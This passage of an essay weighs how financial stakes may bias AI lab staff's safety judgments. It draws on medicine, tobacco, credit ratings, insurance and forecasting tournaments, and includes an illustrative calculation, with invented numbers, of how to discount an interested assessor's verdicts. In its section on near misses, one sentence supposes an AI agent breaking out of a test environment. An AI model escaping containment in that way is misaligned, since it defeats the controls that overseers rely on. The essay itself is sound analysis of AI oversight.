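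It is unclear whether making the product increases the bias. Makers are more attached to their work than outside judges are, but they also know it better. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Exxon researchers in the late 1970s made remarkably accurate predictions of global warming, which the company did not disclose. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that asbestos damaged lungs, because their employees fell ill. In both cases, people inside the company seem to have understood the danger, and the company's interests affected what it told the public.

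*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly compares AI companies to the tobacco industry, which funded research that cast doubt on the harms of smoking. It also points out that five of the 17 authors of a paper on AI policy had company ties that the paper did not disclose. The comparison is weaker for frontier labs whose leaders openly warn that AI could kill everyone, since no tobacco company gave a comparable warning about cigarettes. It fits better where a company plays down a specific harm it has studied privately.

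*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) draws on aviation, medicine and auditing to argue that developers are "structurally incapable of ensuring safety" by evaluating themselves. Evidence from those fields supports outside review, but not such a strong conclusion. A biased assessor can still judge correctly, as METR thought Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Sharing the danger

The best reason to expect less bias at AI labs than in medicine or finance is that an AI catastrophe could kill the engineer who approved the model, along with her children, whereas a drug adviser will probably never take the medicine she votes on.

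An employee's concern for her own safety does more to offset her financial interest in a release when the risk is larger. Suppose she holds the average Anthropic award of $42.9 million, expects a delay to lower the share price by 5%, and would want $1 million to accept a 1% risk of death. The delay would cost her $2.1 million, so if she thought only of herself, she would prefer to release the model unless it had more than a 2.1% chance of killing her. If there is also an 80% chance that another lab will soon release an equally dangerous model anyway, a delay removes only a fifth of the danger, and the threshold rises to about 11%. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 10% would usually put the risk from a single release much lower.

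Most people also care about others, which should lower the threshold. But AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why this may not be enough, using the example of a developer who thinks there is a 1% chance that the model she is developing is the one that threatens humanity. She values humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as her career. A 1% risk to humanity therefore matters less to her than losing a tenth of her career, and she would lose more than that by calling off the project. She is not deceiving herself about the risk, so better evidence would change her decision only if it showed the risk to be much larger.

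A developer's own exposure to the danger could also distort her estimate of the risk, as in the simple model of comfortable beliefs, unless she has the power to stop the project. A shared danger may therefore restrain a chief executive more than an ordinary engineer, although the chief executive usually also has much more money at stake.

Many possible harms from AI would not affect the lab's staff. For example, a model could help criminals attack a hospital's computers without harming anyone at the lab. Weil makes a related point about Underwriters Laboratories, a private company that certifies electrical products. Manufacturers pay for its tests, but the arrangement works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could burn, so they demand a safe one. An AI lab's customers have less reason to insist on safety when the victims are strangers. For such harms, lab staff are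 much like credit raters, whose mistakes cost other people money.

### Judging a risk with no record of catastrophes

Suppose one developer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the first developer is right and 90% if the second is. After ten such years, a listener who began by trusting them equally should think it only 52% likely that the first is right. If they had instead given these figures as the annual default rate for 1,000 bonds, the first would expect one default a year and the second ten, so the listener would probably know whom to trust within a year.

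Such slow feedback makes a larger bias likely, and it prevents researchers from measuring the bias the way they did with credit ratings, by counting failures.

One possible substitute is to score people on questions whose answers are now known. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 people, a mix of experts and forecasters with excellent records, answered questions about threats to humanity and shorter-term developments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100.

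The tournament also shows that accuracy in one field can be a poor guide to accuracy in others. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the forecasters 2.3%. The experts were closer, but they also expected faster progress than the forecasters did in low-cost hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and on those questions they were less accurate. They may have been optimistic about technology in general, which happened to be right for AI. A lab employee who correctly predicted her model's abilities could likewise be a poor judge of its dangers.

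Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to judge risks accurately. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose money on claims, and one that overestimated it would lose customers. Insurers have priced new dangers before, including satellite launches with no history of losses. However, Fortune (2026) notes that insurers have no trusted outside basis for assessing catastrophic AI risk. Outside organisations such as METR already have much of the necessary expertise, but no system requires and rewards independent evaluation. Insurance works worst for the largest dangers. No insurer could pay for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so it would have little financial reason to estimate the likelihood of one correctly. Weil accepts this and proposes public oversight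 for such risks, though he expects insurers to demand precautions that also make catastrophes less likely.

Near misses may be the best evidence available. If a lab's staff judged an AI agent safe shortly before it broke out of a test environment, outsiders could count that judgment as an error even if nobody was hurt. If labs reported enough of these cases, researchers could compare assessors who hold shares with those who don't.

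### Weaknesses of the older evidence

Most of the evidence outside the experiments is correlational and cannot fully separate the influence of financial stakes from the selection of people who were already optimistic. The distinction matters less for deciding how far to trust a lab's reassurance than for deciding whether to take away people's shares, because optimistic staff can miss a danger whatever made them optimistic. However, anyone weighing a lab's reassurance does have to consider that products with industry support might really be better, in which case the favourable judgments would be correct and need no discount.

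Research on conflicts of interest may itself have a publication bias, since a study that finds corruption is more interesting than one that finds nothing. Suppose experts with ties were actually 1.10 times as likely to favour a product, and each study measured this with a standard error of about 10%. If journals published only statistically significant positive results, the average published figure would be about 1.28, close to the 1.26 that reviewers found for guidelines, committee reports and opinion pieces together. That assumption is extreme, because journals have published plenty of null results, including several on FDA votes and executives' shares.

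Undisclosed financial ties bias the results in the opposite direction. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. If a third of a supposedly independent comparison group had such ties, a true relative risk of 1.40 would appear to be 1.24. The published estimates could therefore be too high or too low.

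Studies also differ in what they count. van Lent, Overbeke and Out (2013), in *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source*, found no standard way to classify trials' sponsors or outcomes, which may partly explain why estimates vary so widely. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* cites a nutrition review in which fully industry-funded studies were seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as an unfavourable one, compared with studies without such funding. The figure for drug and device trials was only about 1.3. Someone could therefore make AI developers look corrupt or honest by choosing which estimate to cite.

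Researchers who distrust industry can be biased too. *Does White Hat Bias Confound Obesity Research?* describes Mark Cope and David Allison's finding that publication bias and misrepresentation of data were worse in obesity studies without industry funding. Both researchers had taken money from food companies, so their finding deserves the same scrutiny as any other. According to The New Republic, the physician Lisa Rosenbaum argued that anger at industry pervades the culture of medical research and drives its policies.

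*Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* quotes Thompson to argue that conflict-of-interest rules do not assume most doctors are biased, only that it is often hard to tell which ones are. This is a good defence of such rules at AI labs too, but it does not help listeners estimate how much financial interests influence developers' risk judgments, which they need to know.

### How a listener should adjust

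This example uses invented numbers to show how someone could allow for an assessor's financial interest. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 AI systems are unsafe. A disinterested assessor calls 95% of the safe systems safe, and 20% of the unsafe ones. An assessor who profits from releases calls 99% of the safe systems safe, and 50% of the unsafe ones.

| Illustrative results for 1,000 systems | Disinterested assessor | Interested assessor |
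| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe systems called safe | 855 | 891 |
| Unsafe systems called safe | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of danger after the assessor says "safe" | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| Safe systems that receive a warning | 45 | 9 |
| Unsafe systems that receive a warning | 80 | 50 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 64% | 85% |

Each chance is the number of unsafe systems that received a given verdict, divided by the total number of systems that received it. For the disinterested assessor's reassurances, that is 20 divided by 875.

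The interested assessor's reassurance still lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 5.3%. Her warning is stronger evidence than the other assessor's because she so rarely raises a false alarm. Her warnings would be weaker evidence if she also gained from giving them, as critics say happens when alarm makes a product look powerful. If she warned about 20% of the safe systems and 70% of the unsafe ones, a warning would mean only a 28% chance of danger.

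The example also bears on whether labs should pay the people who assess risk in cash instead of shares. One argument for shares is that colleagues and the public will take a warning more seriously if the person who gives it stands to lose money. The example supports this, since the chance of danger after a warning is 85% when the assessor is interested and 64% when the assessor is disinterested. But the interested assessor warns about only 50 of the 100 unsafe systems, while the disinterested one warns about 80, so 30 more unsafe systems would pass without a warning.

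These results depend on how biased the interested assessor is. In the table, she is 2.5 times as likely as the other assessor to call an unsafe system safe. If the ratio were closer to the 1.26 in medicine, she would do so about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for the other assessor. If the two did not otherwise differ, the chance that a system she called safe was unsafe would be 2.8%, a negligible difference from the other assessor's 2.3%.

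Knowledge matters as well as independence. An outsider with poor access to the model might judge 80% of safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones to be safe. If she called a system safe, there would still be a 6.5% chance that it was dangerous, so a listener would do better to trust the insider with a financial stake. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* advises doctors and patients to rely mainly on authors without financial conflicts. This advice is harder to follow in AI, where fewer independent experts have seen the evidence.

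Asking more insiders helps only if their judgments can differ. If two interested assessors independently said "safe", the chance of danger would fall to 2.8%, still slightly higher than after the same verdict from one disinterested assessor. If they relied on the same test results and talked to the same colleagues, the second opinion might add nothing.

In practice, people often don't adjust for a source's financial interests. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of an invented drug trial, and those who were told that industry had funded it did not find it less reliable. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives found the trial more credible than those who did not. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* similarly found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on family doctors' confidence. Ignoring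 the bias does little harm if it is as small as the average in medicine, but it would be a serious mistake with an assessor who misses half of the unsafe systems.

Listeners can also look at how often an assessor has raised an alarm. With the numbers in the table, a disinterested assessor would have a 7% chance of approving 20 systems in a row, compared with 30% for the interested one. A long run of approvals is therefore a reason for some suspicion, unless the lab can show that it fixed the dangerous systems before anyone assessed them.
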